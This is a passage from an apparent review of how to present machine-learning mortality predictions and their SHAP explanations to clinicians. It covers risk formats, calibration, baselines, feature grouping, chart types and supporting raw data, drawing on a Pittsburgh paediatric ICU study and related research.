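Most of the evidence on those alternatives comes from experiments with the public. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed 161 articles in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, as part of a project called Making Numbers Meaningful. They found strong evidence that a risk seems larger when written as "1 in X" than as a percentage or a rate per 100. The same risk seems equally large in the latter two formats. A nurse who reads 31% on the screen and tells a doctor "one in three"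 may therefore unintentionally make the risk sound worse.

Words convey risk less reliably than numbers. People judged side effects more likely when they read official terms such as "common" than when they read the numbers those terms stand for. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) cites studies in which readers interpreted verbal probabilities less consistently than numerical ones. If a display uses both, the guidance favours putting the number first, as in "31% (high)". The companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), describes a large experiment in which people remembered whole-number percentages best, and recall worsened with each extra decimal place.

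These results may not hold on a hospital ward. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) reports that the project excluded studies of professional audiences. Many of the experiments measured how large or worrying a risk felt, but a doctor comparing 20 patients mainly needs to know which risks are higher and by how much. Effects on worry may also be weaker in people who see such numbers every day.

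Clinicians probably share patients' difficulty with the arithmetic. *Medicines and society* (2025) cites research in which many newly qualified British doctors struggled to pick the better of two treatments from standard measures of benefit. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) describes misreading of percentages and relative risks as widespread among physicians as well as patients.

The most relevant experiment on odds is by Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*. They asked 167 medical students and 162 psychology students how likely someone with a positive test was to be infected. One version gave counts of people. In it, 8 of 10 infected people and 95 of 990 uninfected people test positive, so 8 of the 103 people who test positive are infected. The other version gave starting odds of 10 to 990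 and said that a positive test multiplies them by eight, giving 80 to 990. 36% of students answered correctly with counts and 22% with odds. For two positive tests in a row, 11% answered correctly with odds and 5% with counts, because with odds the student only has to multiply by eight again. The students still found odds much harder to understand.

Odds help people who have to combine several pieces of evidence themselves. A model with SHAP has already combined the evidence, so odds are harder for the clinician to read and offer no advantage. The experiment tested how people calculate from test results, not how they read a finished prediction, but its result is consistent with what happened with the calculator in Pittsburgh.

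### One child on two scales

Odds are hard to avoid behind the screen, because many models add up their evidence in log-odds. The conversion between a risk *p* and its log-odds *x* is

$$x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In an invented example, a model predicts a child's risk by adding one contribution per feature to a baseline, in log-odds. The baseline risk is 2%, or −3.89 in log-odds. The coma score contributes +1.8, creatinine +0.9, lactate (a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen) +0.7 and age −0.3. These sum to +3.1, which brings the log-odds to −0.79, or odds of 0.45 and a risk of 31%.

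| After adding | Log-odds | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | −3.89 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Coma score (+1.8) | −2.09 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Creatinine (+0.9) | −1.19 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Lactate (+0.7) | −0.49 | 0.61 | 38% |
| Age (−0.3) | −0.79 | 0.45 | 31% |

In this order, the coma score raises the risk by 9 points, from 2% to 11%. If it comes last, after the other three features have brought the risk to 7%, it raises the risk by 24 points, to 31%. Its log-odds contribution is +1.8 both times. Percentages have to stay between 0 and 100, so a given step in log-odds moves the risk only slightly near either end and much more in the middle.

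The earlier example of a coma score and creatinine also gave different points in different orders, but that model included an interaction that made the combination worse than the sum of its parts. This model has no such interaction in log-odds. The difference between 9 and 24 arises entirely because a log-odds contribution of +1.8 has no single equivalent in percentage points, so choosing a simpler model of this kind would not remove it.

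### What to write beside the bars

A designer who shows the total as a percentage still has to decide what the bars should show. The first option is to calculate the SHAP values on the probabilities. The table shows the result for this child, using a single reference patient with a predicted risk of 2%. It also shows the same contributions as odds ratios (the number by which each feature multiplies the odds).

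| Feature | Log-odds | Odds ratio | SHAP on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma score | +1.8 | 6.0 | +16 points |
| Creatinine | +0.9 | 2.5 | +9 points |
| Lactate | +0.7 | 2.0 | +7 points |
| Age | −0.3 | 0.74 | −3 points |
| All four | +3.1 | 22 | +29 points |

The percentage points add up to the difference between 2% and 31%, which a reader can check. But they change from patient to patient, even though this model is additive in log-odds. This child's coma score adds 16 points, but the same score would add 9 in a child with no other abnormality. In a child already at 90%, the same +1.8 in log-odds would only bring the risk to 98%. A random forest like the one in Pittsburgh averages the probabilities from its trees, so its SHAP values can be in percentage points from the start.

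The second option is to draw the bars in log-odds without numbers and print only the baseline and final risk as percentages. The reader can see that the coma score mattered twice as much as creatinine, but has no figures to misuse, for example by subtracting 16 from 31 to guess the benefit of treatment. However, the reader can't check that the bars add up. The Part 1 review found that people calculated better from bars with number labels than from either bars or numbers alone. Bars without numbers also look the same for a child whose risk rises from 2% to 11% as for one whose risk rises from 90% to 98%.

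Percentages printed along the log-odds axis would be unevenly spaced, with 2% as far from 11% as 7% is from 31%. Logarithmic scales can also affect how people judge a risk. Ancker and colleagues report that people perceived risks as higher on a logarithmic number line than in the form "1 in X", but the charts also showed other risks for comparison, which may have caused the effect.

The third option is to show odds ratios, which are exact and, in a model of this kind, the same for every patient. But a clinician who sees "6.0" beside the coma score will probably think that the score makes death six times as likely. That is nearly right when the risk is low, since going from 2% to 11% is a factor of 5.5, but at higher risk the same odds ratio takes 7% to 31%, a factor of 4.5. All four features together multiply the odds by 22, and multiplying the 2% risk by 22 would give 44%, while the actual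 risk is 31%. *From Effect Sizes to Clinical Probabilities* (2026), which discusses how to explain the results of acupuncture trials, also notes that odds ratios are hard to interpret intuitively and exaggerate effects when the outcome is common.

Percentage points seem the least bad choice for a ward screen, because clinicians asked for that unit and the contributions add up. The label should make clear that the values apply only to this patient now. Log-odds are better for developers checking the model, because on that scale a contribution that changes from patient to patient shows that the model contains an interaction.

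### Calibration

A reader can take a predicted risk of 31% literally only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 31 of every 100 children who receive that prediction die. An area under the ROC curve of 0.94 doesn't show this, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Dividing every prediction by three would change 31% to about 10% but leave the area at 0.94. Barda and colleagues report how well their model ranks patients, but not whether its percentages match the death rates.

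The choice of records probably inflated the 0.94, and it is also a reason to doubt the percentages. The model probably overestimates the risk for very sick children who are in the middle of a stay and will recover, because they look more like the children who died than like survivors about to go home. Clinicians would want a number for these patients in particular.

The usual check is to group patients by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with the proportion who died. This comparison needs many deaths to be reliable, and the Pittsburgh test data had 51. Suppose 20 children had predictions of around 30% and six of them died. The observed death rate would match the predictions, but with so few children the true rate could be from about 15% to 52%.

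A hospital can correct a badly calibrated model by adjusting its predictions to match observed death rates. The explanation must then add up to the corrected prediction. If the screen showed 20% while the bars added up to 31%, clinicians would be right to distrust both. In a simple case, subtracting 0.6 from every prediction in log-odds would lower this child's risk from 31% to 20% and the baseline from 2% to 1.1%, without changing the four contributions in log-odds. The software would have to recalculate the contributions in percentage points.

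The display also has to state which people and what period a calibrated percentage covers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, objects to statements such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they leave out which people the figure describes. The Pittsburgh model estimates the risk of dying in hospital, but it is meant to give 24 hours' warning, so a doctor could easily read 31% as the risk of death by tomorrow. A safer label would be "31% risk of death before leaving hospital", with the comparison group beside it.

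### The baseline on the screen

Participants in Pittsburgh said that a predicted risk of 40% was more worrying if they knew the baseline was 2%, and they asked the team to make the baseline more prominent. The final display shows the predicted risk and the baseline at the top, as percentages. The request is sensible because one participant had already compared a child with the average from memory and probably got it wrong. Studies of the public give mixed support for adding an average. About half of the 15 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected showed some effect on how people perceived their own risk. But the clinicians wanted the baseline to help them interpret the predicted risk, not to change how worried someone feels.

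The SHAP baseline depends on the reference patients, so it may differ from the death rate on the ward. If the model overestimates risks, the baseline will be too high. The reference patients may also be out of date. In the Pittsburgh data, 1.7% of stays in the training year ended in death, compared with 2.0% the following year. That difference is small enough to be harmless, but the gap could be much larger in a specialised unit with sicker children.

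Averaging in log-odds causes another discrepancy. Suppose nine reference patients have a predicted risk of 1% and a tenth has a risk of 11%. Their average risk is 2%. If the software averages the log-odds instead and converts the result to a percentage, the baseline is 1.3%. The calculation is correct, but a doctor who knows that 2% of the unit's patients die will wonder why the screen shows a different figure.

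The simplest solution is to use recent patients from the same unit as the reference set and to calculate SHAP values on the probability scale. If the model is calibrated, the baseline should then be close to the observed death rate, and one number can serve as both. If the two still differ, the top of the screen should show the observed death rate, and the start of the chart should be labelled something like "average predicted risk". Calling both "baseline" would invite readers to confuse them.

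### Showing the trend

A small line graph of the predicted risk over the past day or two, placed beside the current percentage, would show nurses the trend they asked for. Barda and colleagues left it out because they had designed the display to explain single predictions, but they suggest testing the graph and the display together.

Subtracting yesterday's SHAP values from today's correctly explains a rise in risk in log-odds but not in probability. Suppose the child's lactate was normal yesterday and everything else was the same. Yesterday's risk was then 18%, and lactate accounts for the whole increase to 31%. In log-odds, the subtraction correctly gives +0.7 for lactate and zero for the rest.

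The same subtraction is misleading in percentage points. The coma score added 12 points to the risk yesterday and adds 16 today, because the rise in lactate has moved the child to a steeper part of the curve. Creatinine's contribution grows from 7 to 9 for the same reason. A nurse who saw both bars grow overnight might look for a change in the child's consciousness or kidneys that never happened. A display of the change should therefore calculate it in log-odds and describe the result in words, such as "Risk up from 18% to 31% since yesterday, because lactate rose".

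The Pittsburgh model would need further testing before anyone plotted its predicted risk over time. Its data contained one prediction per hospital stay, so the high overall score doesn't show whether a rise in predicted risk from Monday to Tuesday means that a child is getting worse. Some of the change could come from a new test result filling a gap in the record.

### Showing uncertainty

One participant asked, "Do I get a confidence interval somewhere?" The researchers may have influenced this request, since the moderator's guide listed confidence intervals as a prompt when asking what information was missing. The question is still reasonable, especially for a model whose training data included only 42 deaths.

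A risk of 31% already expresses uncertainty about whether the child will die, and an interval around it shows how far off the estimate itself might be. One way to calculate the interval is to train the model many times on random resamples of the patients and see how much this child's prediction varies. The result might be 31%, with a range from 18% to 47%. The individual bars could have ranges too, but four bars with three numbers each would be a lot to read during a ward round.

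Research with the public suggests that many readers would not understand the range. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports randomised trials in which adults read the results of a study about wearing glasses. Adding a margin of error helped only a minority interpret the statistical uncertainty, and led people to think the evidence as a whole was less certain than it was. Ancker and colleagues found conflicting results on whether a range makes a risk seem larger, with five of 12 findings showing that it did. Clinicians have more practice with confidence intervals in published trials, but a range around one patient's probability is less familiar, and these studies didn't test it.

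Clinicians may find a warning about a specific weakness in the prediction more useful. "No lactate result for 14 hours" shows a doctor what to do next, and "Few children in the training data were this young" gives a reason to rely less on the predicted risk. The German ventilation display similarly put a warning about unusual input values next to its recommendation. An interval can be available on request. Rounding the risk also helps, because 31.18% implies more precision than a model trained on 42 deaths can have.

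## Choosing how many factors to show and how to arrange them

A doctor who spent one second on each of the Pittsburgh model's 146 features would need almost two and a half minutes per child, or about 50 minutes for a unit of 20. The doctor would spend most of that time on features that barely affected the prediction. A plain ranked list also scatters related features. The latest creatinine value might come third, its rise from the lowest value eleventh and its highest value fortieth, so a doctor couldn't quickly see how much kidney function contributed to the prediction. A designer therefore has to decide what each row represents, how to order the rows, how many to show at first and what kind of chart to use.

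### One row per feature or one per test

Every participant in Pittsburgh preferred feature groups to single features. Barda reports that single-feature rows seemed to take more effort to read. One participant using a grouped chart noticed that an 8% risk was "being driven largely by this neuro bucket" and then asked what was happening there.

*CHiRPE* (2026) describes a comparable result for a model that works on clinical text, where the usual SHAP chart has a bar for every word. Clinical experts rated all the new formats above the word-by-word bars and heatmaps. They rated charts of whole symptoms with a short written summary highest, so showing symptoms instead of words may explain only part of the preference.

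Someone also has to decide which features to group together. The Pittsburgh team grouped them by test or vital sign. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) calls this grouping by type, and also describes grouping features that are statistically dependent. Creatinine and urea, for example, are both waste products that the kidneys clear, and they often rise together. SHAP spreads the joint effect of such features over all of them, so one large effect can appear as several short bars. Grouping by dependence shows that effect as one bar, but the group may be harder to name.

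Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for grouping features and that it may help to explain the same prediction with several groupings. Some Pittsburgh participants wanted larger groups, such as all the electrolytes (sodium, potassium and other salts in the blood). Larger groups mean fewer rows, but features within a row are more likely to push the prediction in opposite directions.

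### Features that cancel each other out

Suppose the baseline risk is 2% and the model predicts 11% for one child. The table shows invented SHAP values in percentage points, first summed for each group and then with increases and decreases separated.

| Feature group | SHAP values of its features | Net value | Total raising risk | Total lowering risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
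| Creatinine | +2, +1 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | +6, +3, −7 | +2 | +9 | −7 |
| Age | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A chart of net values puts blood pressure third, well below lactate, although blood pressure accounts for the two largest contributions in the explanation. The +6 might come from a pressure that is too low now, the +3 from an even lower reading last night, and the −7 from the rise since then. A doctor who knows that a drug caused the rise would not find it very reassuring. The Pittsburgh model had no data on medication, so the −7 would be the same with or without the drug.

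The final Pittsburgh display avoids this problem by totalling the increases and decreases within each group separately. For this child, the blood pressure row would have a bar of 9 points on one side and 7 on the other. Ranking rows by their longer bar seems safer than ranking them by the combined length of both bars, which could put a group at the top just because it has many small effects that offset one another.

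Separate totals can mislead too. Some models, including ordinary regressions, can give two nearly identical inputs large weights with opposite signs. The row would then show a strong conflict with no clinical meaning. A clinician could discover this only by looking at the individual features, so the display has to make them easy to reach.

Grouping can also change how much credit each test receives. The simplest method, used for the totals above, is to calculate a SHAP value for each feature and add up the values within each group. Jullum and colleagues instead treat each group as a single player, so the software supplies or withholds all the blood pressure features together. Suppose a model adds 12 points only when it is given a low pressure, a falling pressure and a high lactate together. SHAP gives each feature 4 points, so blood pressure gets 8 and lactate gets 4. If the two groups are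 the players, each gets 6.

The two methods agree if the model adds up a separate contribution from each group and the groups are independent. Neither condition is likely to hold in intensive care, where poor blood flow can lower blood pressure and raise lactate in the same child. When several tests produce an effect jointly, simple addition tends to give more credit to the test that supplies more features.

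Treating groups as players is also much faster. By Jullum and colleagues' calculation, going from 50 features to five groups cuts the work by a factor of more than 10<sup>13</sup>. A dozen groups form only 4,096 coalitions, so the software can go through all of them. Simply adding up the features' values has an advantage on a ward display, though Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer it. If a group treated as one player shows 6 points and its two features have 4 each, a clinician who opens the group will find numbers that don't add up. A single group value also can't show that blood pressure pushed the risk both up and down. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that grouping may disguise single contributions of interest, but they think the benefits far outweigh this when there are many features. If clinicians can open each group, adding up the features' values and showing both directions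 seems the better compromise.

### The order of the rows

Ordering the rows by size shows first what mattered most in this prediction, which is the most common question. However, it may separate related tests. For the child above, a doctor thinking about the circulation would want to see blood pressure and lactate together, but a longer list might put several unrelated rows between them.

Barda found some evidence in earlier research that people prefer meaningful groupings to ranked lists and favour explanations that include abnormal or controllable causes. The mock-ups therefore split the factors by direction to highlight what was abnormal, and sorted them by type of assessment to highlight what staff could control.

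Nurses tended to prefer sorting by type of assessment, which fits their wish for information they could act on. Physicians showed no clear preference. One participant liked the version with separate laboratory and physical assessments because "that's how my brain thinks". Another preferred the five factors that raised the risk most and the five that lowered it most, and complained of "graph fatigue" with the version sorted by assessment.

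Sorting by assessment has a risk that doesn't show up in the votes. Under a heading such as "Laboratory tests", a list of contributions can look like a list of things to correct, even though a SHAP value doesn't estimate the effect of treatment. Staff also can't reliably tell from the category what they can change. A low coma score, for example, is a physical assessment, but it may be due to sedation, which staff can reduce, or to a brain injury, which they may be unable to reverse.

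Splitting the list by direction has different drawbacks. Blood pressure would appear in both lists, and a hurried reader might notice only one of them. If both lists are the same length, small reassuring factors could take up half the chart for a child at 60% risk. Ordering by size, with both directions on one row, is probably the best default for checking a prediction. A team designing mainly for nurses has reason to start with assessment types instead, provided the largest factors stand out wherever they fall.

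### How much to show at first

Nurses in Pittsburgh leaned towards a fixed display with little to process ("The less you have to do the better"). Physicians tended to want a display they could adjust. Barda links this difference to nurses wanting to act on the model and physicians wanting to investigate with it.

One participant thought the hover boxes, which listed the individual features in a group, gave everyone the basic data and let those who wanted more detail find it. But some participants did not know they could scroll, because the control lacked a standard icon. If people in a moderated session miss it, staff on a ward will too, and they may believe they have seen everything. Hover boxes are also awkward on a touchscreen and don't work on a printout.

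The right number of rows is harder to settle. In the German study of ventilator advice, physicians and nurses preferred a chart with seven bars. The interviews by Haas and colleagues also used a SHAP chart of seven parameters, and 12 of the 15 professionals ranked it first among the three explanations. Eight praised the overview it gave. Ten commented positively on the level of detail and five negatively. The interviews don't show that seven rows are enough for a larger model, because their model had only seven inputs and the chart left nothing out. When a chart shows seven of 146 features, the reader has to trust that the rest are unimportant.

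A designer could have the software add rows until they covered a set share of the explanation, for example 90% of all the movement up and down, instead of fixing the number of rows. A child with one failing organ might need three rows, while a child with several might need 12. Barda cites research in which people often wanted more detail when the predicted risk was high, and this rule would often supply it. But the chart would change length from patient to patient, which would make it slower to scan. In either case, the display should give the remaining factors two totals, one for increases and one for decreases, because a single row reading "other factors +1" could stand for eight points up and seven down.

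Haas and colleagues conclude that a quick overview with optional detail may work best, which is close to what the Pittsburgh physicians wanted. It could also suit the nurses if the overview makes sense on its own, so that someone who never opens a box or scrolls would still form a correct idea of why the risk is high.

### Tornado plot or force plot

*Explainable AI based ensemble model for the identification of Schizophrenia prodromal phase* describes force plots as placing the most influential factors next to the boundary between the red and blue segments. Someone reading from left to right therefore sees the weakest factor first.

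The order of the factors confused focus group participants in Pittsburgh. One said that "you read left to right" and so assumed that the leftmost item, from the oxygen monitor, contributed most. According to Barda, the factor that raised the risk most was at the far right. The mistake is serious because the participant misidentified the main cause, and nothing on the chart would have corrected it.

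Reading direction also depends on the language. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) corrects SHAP chart labels that software garbles in right-to-left scripts such as Urdu and Arabic. It also notes that the force plot has an unusually strong horizontal flow from the base value to the prediction. A hospital working in one of these languages would have to consider that flow as well as the text. The rows of a tornado plot run from top to bottom, so the largest factor comes first in either kind of script.

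Tornado plots also make lengths easier to compare, because all the bars start from the same central line. But they don't show how the bars combine into the prediction. The force plot shows this better, because its red and blue bars meet at the predicted risk. One participant thought the force plot showed the most visually because "you can see every element". Another wondered about a pie chart, which would not work because a slice can't represent a factor that lowers the risk.

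Nurses found the tornado plot easier to understand, while physicians were divided. Barda considered letting users switch between tornado and force plots but decided against it because some participants had found the force plot confusing. This was reasonable, since someone who misreads a force plot may act on the wrong factor, and those who slightly prefer it lose little by reading a tornado plot instead. Switching could also leave a doctor and a nurse looking at different charts while discussing the same child.

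The waterfall plot, which was not among the mock-ups, is a compromise between the two. It keeps the rows of a tornado plot and lets the reader follow the total from the baseline to the prediction, but its bars no longer share a starting line. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) adds that a standard waterfall plot works only when the model produces a single number. It would suit a model that predicts the risk of death, but not one that predicts which of several complications a child will develop.

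Printing the size of each contribution also seems to help. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of studies in which 818 non-experts looked at explanations of models that approved or refused loans, including SHAP force and waterfall plots. People understood the explanations better when the charts gave explicit values for the contributions. They also trusted the models less, because clearer charts made the models' bias easier to notice. Neither the people nor the task was clinical, but the result is a warning against judging a chart by how much trust it produces.

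### The final explanation panel

The Pittsburgh team's final display shows the predicted risk and the baseline above a tornado plot with one row per feature group, in order of decreasing influence. For the child in the earlier example, it would show a predicted risk of 11% and a baseline of 2%, and the blood pressure row would have bars in both directions.

Pointing at a row opens a box listing the individual features in that group. In this box, the team replaced labels such as "Cr change from min > 0.35" with phrases such as "Cr has increased since minimum value", as participants had asked. The reader can scroll to more groups, show only one type of assessment, such as laboratory tests, or separate the factors that raise the risk from those that lower it. Selecting a row highlights the matching entries in a table of raw values and plots the measurements over time.

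The panel follows the unanimous preferences. Where participants disagreed, the team chose a default and added controls. This suits physicians, the intended users, but nurses who wanted a fixed display got a panel with scrolling, hover boxes and several ways to rearrange it. The team drew the final version after the sessions, and each participant had attended only one, so the focus groups could not show whether the controls were now easier to find or whether people understood a row with two bars.

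### Measurements over time

A tornado plot works well when each test is reduced to a few summary features, but some models use every hourly reading. Xian and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a random forest on data from 4,608 patients to estimate the probability that an adult in intensive care will need a breathing tube within the next hour. It uses ten measurements taken over several hours, including heart rate, breathing rate and the proportion of oxygen in the air the patient receives. A standard SHAP chart would give each hour's value its own bar, breaking up the trends that clinicians look for.

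Xian and colleagues designed three displays that keep the time order: a force plot adapted to show time, a bar chart of each measurement's importance over time, and a heatmap (a grid in which colour shows the size of a number) that combined the raw measurements with their SHAP values. They recruited clinicians through Prolific, an online service that finds people for surveys, and kept 206 responses after quality checks. The survey had seven multiple-choice questions on reading the displays, followed by ratings.

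| Display | Share of clinicians who preferred it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | about 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

Clinicians also rated the heatmap highest for usefulness, ease of use and willingness to use it. Xian and colleagues attribute this to having the measurements and the model's contributions in one view, whereas the other two displays left clinicians to connect them mentally. This is plausible and fits how often the Pittsburgh participants turned to the raw data. Yet clinicians answered about one question in four incorrectly with the heatmap, compared with one in 12 with the force plot. They saw the displays only briefly, and practice might narrow the gap, but the survey does not show whether it would.

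The force plot's 92% also weakens the case against that format. The Pittsburgh complaints came from a few people looking at one version, while this test involved many more clinicians and a version redesigned for the task. The problem may be where the designer puts the largest factor, in which case a force plot with a clearer reading order could be acceptable.

In heatmaps of this kind, the colour of a reading from three hours ago shows how much that reading contributes to the current prediction, but a nurse could easily take it for the patient's risk at that time. Successive readings are also closely related, so SHAP may divide the effect of a persistently high heart rate among several pale cells. A total at the end of each measurement's row would show the combined effect, with increases and decreases kept separate for the same reason as in the tornado plot.

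### Matching the options to the readers

The last column of the table lists problems that a design team can watch for when clinicians try out a mock-up.

| Decision | Option | What favours it | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single features | Developers checking a model | One test fills several scattered rows |
| | Feature groups | A clinician's first look | Readers can't find which value in the group matters |
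| Group total | Net value | Features that all push the same way | A group with large opposing values sits near the bottom |
| | Separate totals | Groups that mix current values and trends | Readers can't explain why one test has two bars |
| Order | Size | Checking one prediction quickly | Readers hunt for related tests |
| | Direction | Weighing reasons for and against a high risk | Readers notice a test in one list and miss it in the other |
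| | Type of assessment | Nursing work, or a review by type of finding | Readers treat the laboratory list as a list of things to correct |
| Amount | Fixed | Brief looks and shared screens | The "other factors" totals are among the largest |
| | Adjustable | Investigating a surprising prediction | Readers don't discover the hidden rows |
| Chart | Tornado plot | Comparing the sizes of factors | Readers can't say how the bars lead to the predicted risk |
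| | Force plot | Few factors, and a need to see the total push each way | Readers name the leftmost factor as the largest |
| | Waterfall plot | Following the sum from baseline to prediction | Readers judge a bar by where it ends instead of its length |
| | Heatmap | Hourly measurements | Readers take an old reading's colour for the risk at that time |

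## Adding raw data, clinical context and written summaries

Doctors may be unable to judge the factors in a chart even when it lists the right ones. Participants in Barda and colleagues' Pittsburgh study said it helped to see the current creatinine value, the lowest value and the exact size of the rise beside a label such as "Cr change from min > 0.35". Two earlier studies also found that clinicians used raw patient data to check a probability-based tool.

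The label leaves out so much because the team grouped the values into bands before training the model. Suppose one child's creatinine rises from 0.3 to 0.7 mg/dL, another child's rises from 0.3 to 3.0, and that of a teenager with long-standing kidney disease rises from 4.0 to 4.4. All three fall in the same band, although the second child's kidneys are failing and the teenager may be no worse than usual. A better chart of this feature could not distinguish them, because the model received the same value for all three.

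### The table of raw values

Every mock-up therefore included a table of the values before banding. In the final display, the table gives each feature's description, value and contribution to the risk. For features that measure a trend, it also gives the direction, which participants had asked for. The table below follows this format, with an added column for time. It uses invented values for the child in the earlier grouping example, whose predicted risk was 11% against a baseline of 2%.

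| Feature | Value | Time | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, latest | 44 mmHg | 07:00 today | | +6 |
| Blood pressure, lowest | 37 mmHg | 23:00 yesterday | | +3 |
| Blood pressure, change since lowest | +7 mmHg | Since 23:00 yesterday | Rising | −7 |
| Lactate, latest | 4.1 mmol/L | 05:40 today | | +5 |
| Creatinine, change since lowest | +0.5 mg/dL (0.4 to 0.9) | Since 06:00 on Monday | Rising | +2 |
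| Creatinine, latest | 0.9 mg/dL | 05:40 today | | +1 |
| Age | 6 years | | | −1 |

The time column matters because "since minimum" could refer to this morning or three weeks ago. The table can also show "no result", because a missing value can have its own SHAP value.

The units of raw values also matter. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, tested two ways of explaining heart disease predictions. A participant who worked in Estonian primary care had to convert the cholesterol values from mg/dL to the mmol/L used there. Participants also asked for normal ranges beside the values. In a children's hospital, those ranges would have to change with the patient's age.

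### Time plots and linked panels

Participants used the plots of laboratory results and vital signs over time to investigate suspicious values, judge trends and find out what was normal for a particular patient. Clinicians need the surrounding readings to interpret a value such as the arterial pressure of 250 that one participant called physiologically impossible. One reading of 250 among readings near 75 is probably an error, which can happen when someone flushes the tube in the artery, but a run of high readings would need a different explanation.

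An error of this kind can affect the prediction long after it happened. Some features record a patient's highest or lowest value, so a false reading of 250 could remain the highest pressure for the rest of the stay. Participants asked the team to mark the points the software used to calculate the features, and the final display marks them. If the marked maximum is an isolated spike, the doctor can tell the bar for that feature is based on a bad reading.

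When preparing the data, the team also merged blood pressures from cuffs with those from arterial lines. The two can differ in the same patient, so a sudden jump on the plot may only mean that staff switched methods. Plotting the two kinds of reading with different symbols would keep clinicians from mistaking such a jump for a change in the patient.

The mock-ups already linked some of the panels, and one participant liked going from the chart to the matching table entry. Another asked whether clicking on lactate could bring up both the plot and the table entries, and the final display does this. It also has two time plots, so the doctor can compare blood pressure and lactate over the same hours. Pointing at a reading shows its exact value and time.

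Without these links, the doctor would have to find a few rows among 146 and then choose the same test again from a menu. But the links steer attention towards whatever the model ranked highly. A problem the model missed has no bar to click on, so the display can't replace looking through the patient's record.

### A low coma score under sedation

The clearest example of missing context is the high risk predicted for the sedated and paralysed child, which participants had objected to. Such a child can't open their eyes, speak or move, so they get the lowest coma score whatever the state of their brain. Without medication data, the model treated the low score as it would in any other child, and the explanation listed it as a main cause of the high predicted risk. Participants said they would give such a prediction less weight.

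The SHAP chart correctly shows that the coma score raised the prediction. The problem is that the model could not take the drugs into account, so better colours, grouping or ordering would not help. A doctor has to know about the drugs. The child's own doctor will, but someone covering the unit at night might not.

Context can also make a factor more worrying. One participant noticed that the coma score accounted for nearly everything bad in a prediction, then saw a brain tumour among the diagnoses and said "I'd give it much more weight".

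A note reading only "sedated" could cause a different mistake. If the coma score dropped at 01:00 and the sedative started at 03:00, the drug doesn't explain the drop, and a doctor who assumes it does could miss a bleed in the brain. A strip under the coma score plot, marking when the drug was running, would show which came first.

The lasting fix is to add medications to the model, as participants suggested. Barda and colleagues also propose letting clinicians record when and why a prediction might be wrong. Comments such as "scored under sedation" would warn the next doctor and give the developers a list of cases to correct.

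### What can stay in the patient record

The mock-ups showed the child's age, length of stay and current diagnoses. The final panel leaves these out, along with the treatments participants had asked to see. The team wanted less on one screen and assumed the hospital would build the panel into its electronic record, where staff could easily find this information. When Barda later tested the display in a laboratory, a banner and a separate tab showed the clinical context.

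The team left information about sedation in the record, so a doctor has to suspect sedation before looking it up, and a long bar beside "coma score" gives no reason to suspect it. A better rule would be to show any fact that changes the meaning of a factor already on the chart and leave everything else in the record.

| Factor on the chart | Context to show beside it |
|---|---|
| Low coma score | Sedatives and paralysing drugs with their start times; known brain injury or tumour |
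| Blood pressure | Drugs that raise it; whether the reading came from a cuff or an arterial line |
| High creatinine | The child's usual level; dialysis |

This rule takes work, because clinicians have to write the pairs and the software has to recognise every relevant drug. It also creates a risk that staff who are used to seeing a sedation note will take its absence to mean that the child is not sedated. The display should therefore show "no sedatives recorded" instead of a blank.

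The team also left out recommended actions and "what if" controls, which would let a doctor change an input and see the new prediction. Several participants wanted help reducing the risk, and one asked, "Can I do anything to mitigate that risk of mortality". Barda and colleagues think both additions might be useful. Leaving them out was prudent for this model, because a doctor could easily mistake a "what if" result for the benefit of treatment.

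### Written summaries

Some participants wanted the software to explain the risk in a sentence, as a colleague would. Barda's example describes a patient at high risk "because they are comatose, newly hypotensive, have been progressively hypoxic", with newly developed lactic acidosis. (Hypotensive means having low blood pressure, and hypoxic means short of oxygen.) This is much quicker to read than a chart, but it contains information that SHAP doesn't provide. Someone has to turn several features into a diagnosis such as lactic acidosis, and decide what counts as new. Readers could also take "because" to mean the reason the child might die instead of the reason the model gave a high number, and "comatose" would be wrong for the sedated child.

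The final Pittsburgh display has no written summary. Language models have since made such summaries easy to produce, and *CHiRPE* tests them with clinical experts. The system uses interview transcripts to identify young people at high risk of psychosis. Each interview covers 15 groups of symptoms in a fixed order, so the system splits the transcript by symptom, has a language model summarise each part, and passes the summaries to a classifier. The system then averages the SHAP values within each symptom. A second language model writes up to three sentences about an influential symptom and adds a quotation from the interview.

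Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants rated how easy seven kinds of explanation were to interpret, from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with influential words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| The most influential sentences, extracted as they stood | 4.25 |
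| Bar chart of symptoms with one written summary | 4.32 |

The last four ratings did not differ significantly, so the study gives no good reason to prefer a newly written summary to sentences that the classifier had already processed. Extracting sentences is safer because the software can't add anything to them. Of the 20 comments that the team analysed, six favoured a chart with text, while four asked for something shorter, such as bullet points. The ratings measure whether people felt they understood, and the questionnaire's introduction described the system as "very exciting", which may have made the experts more generous.

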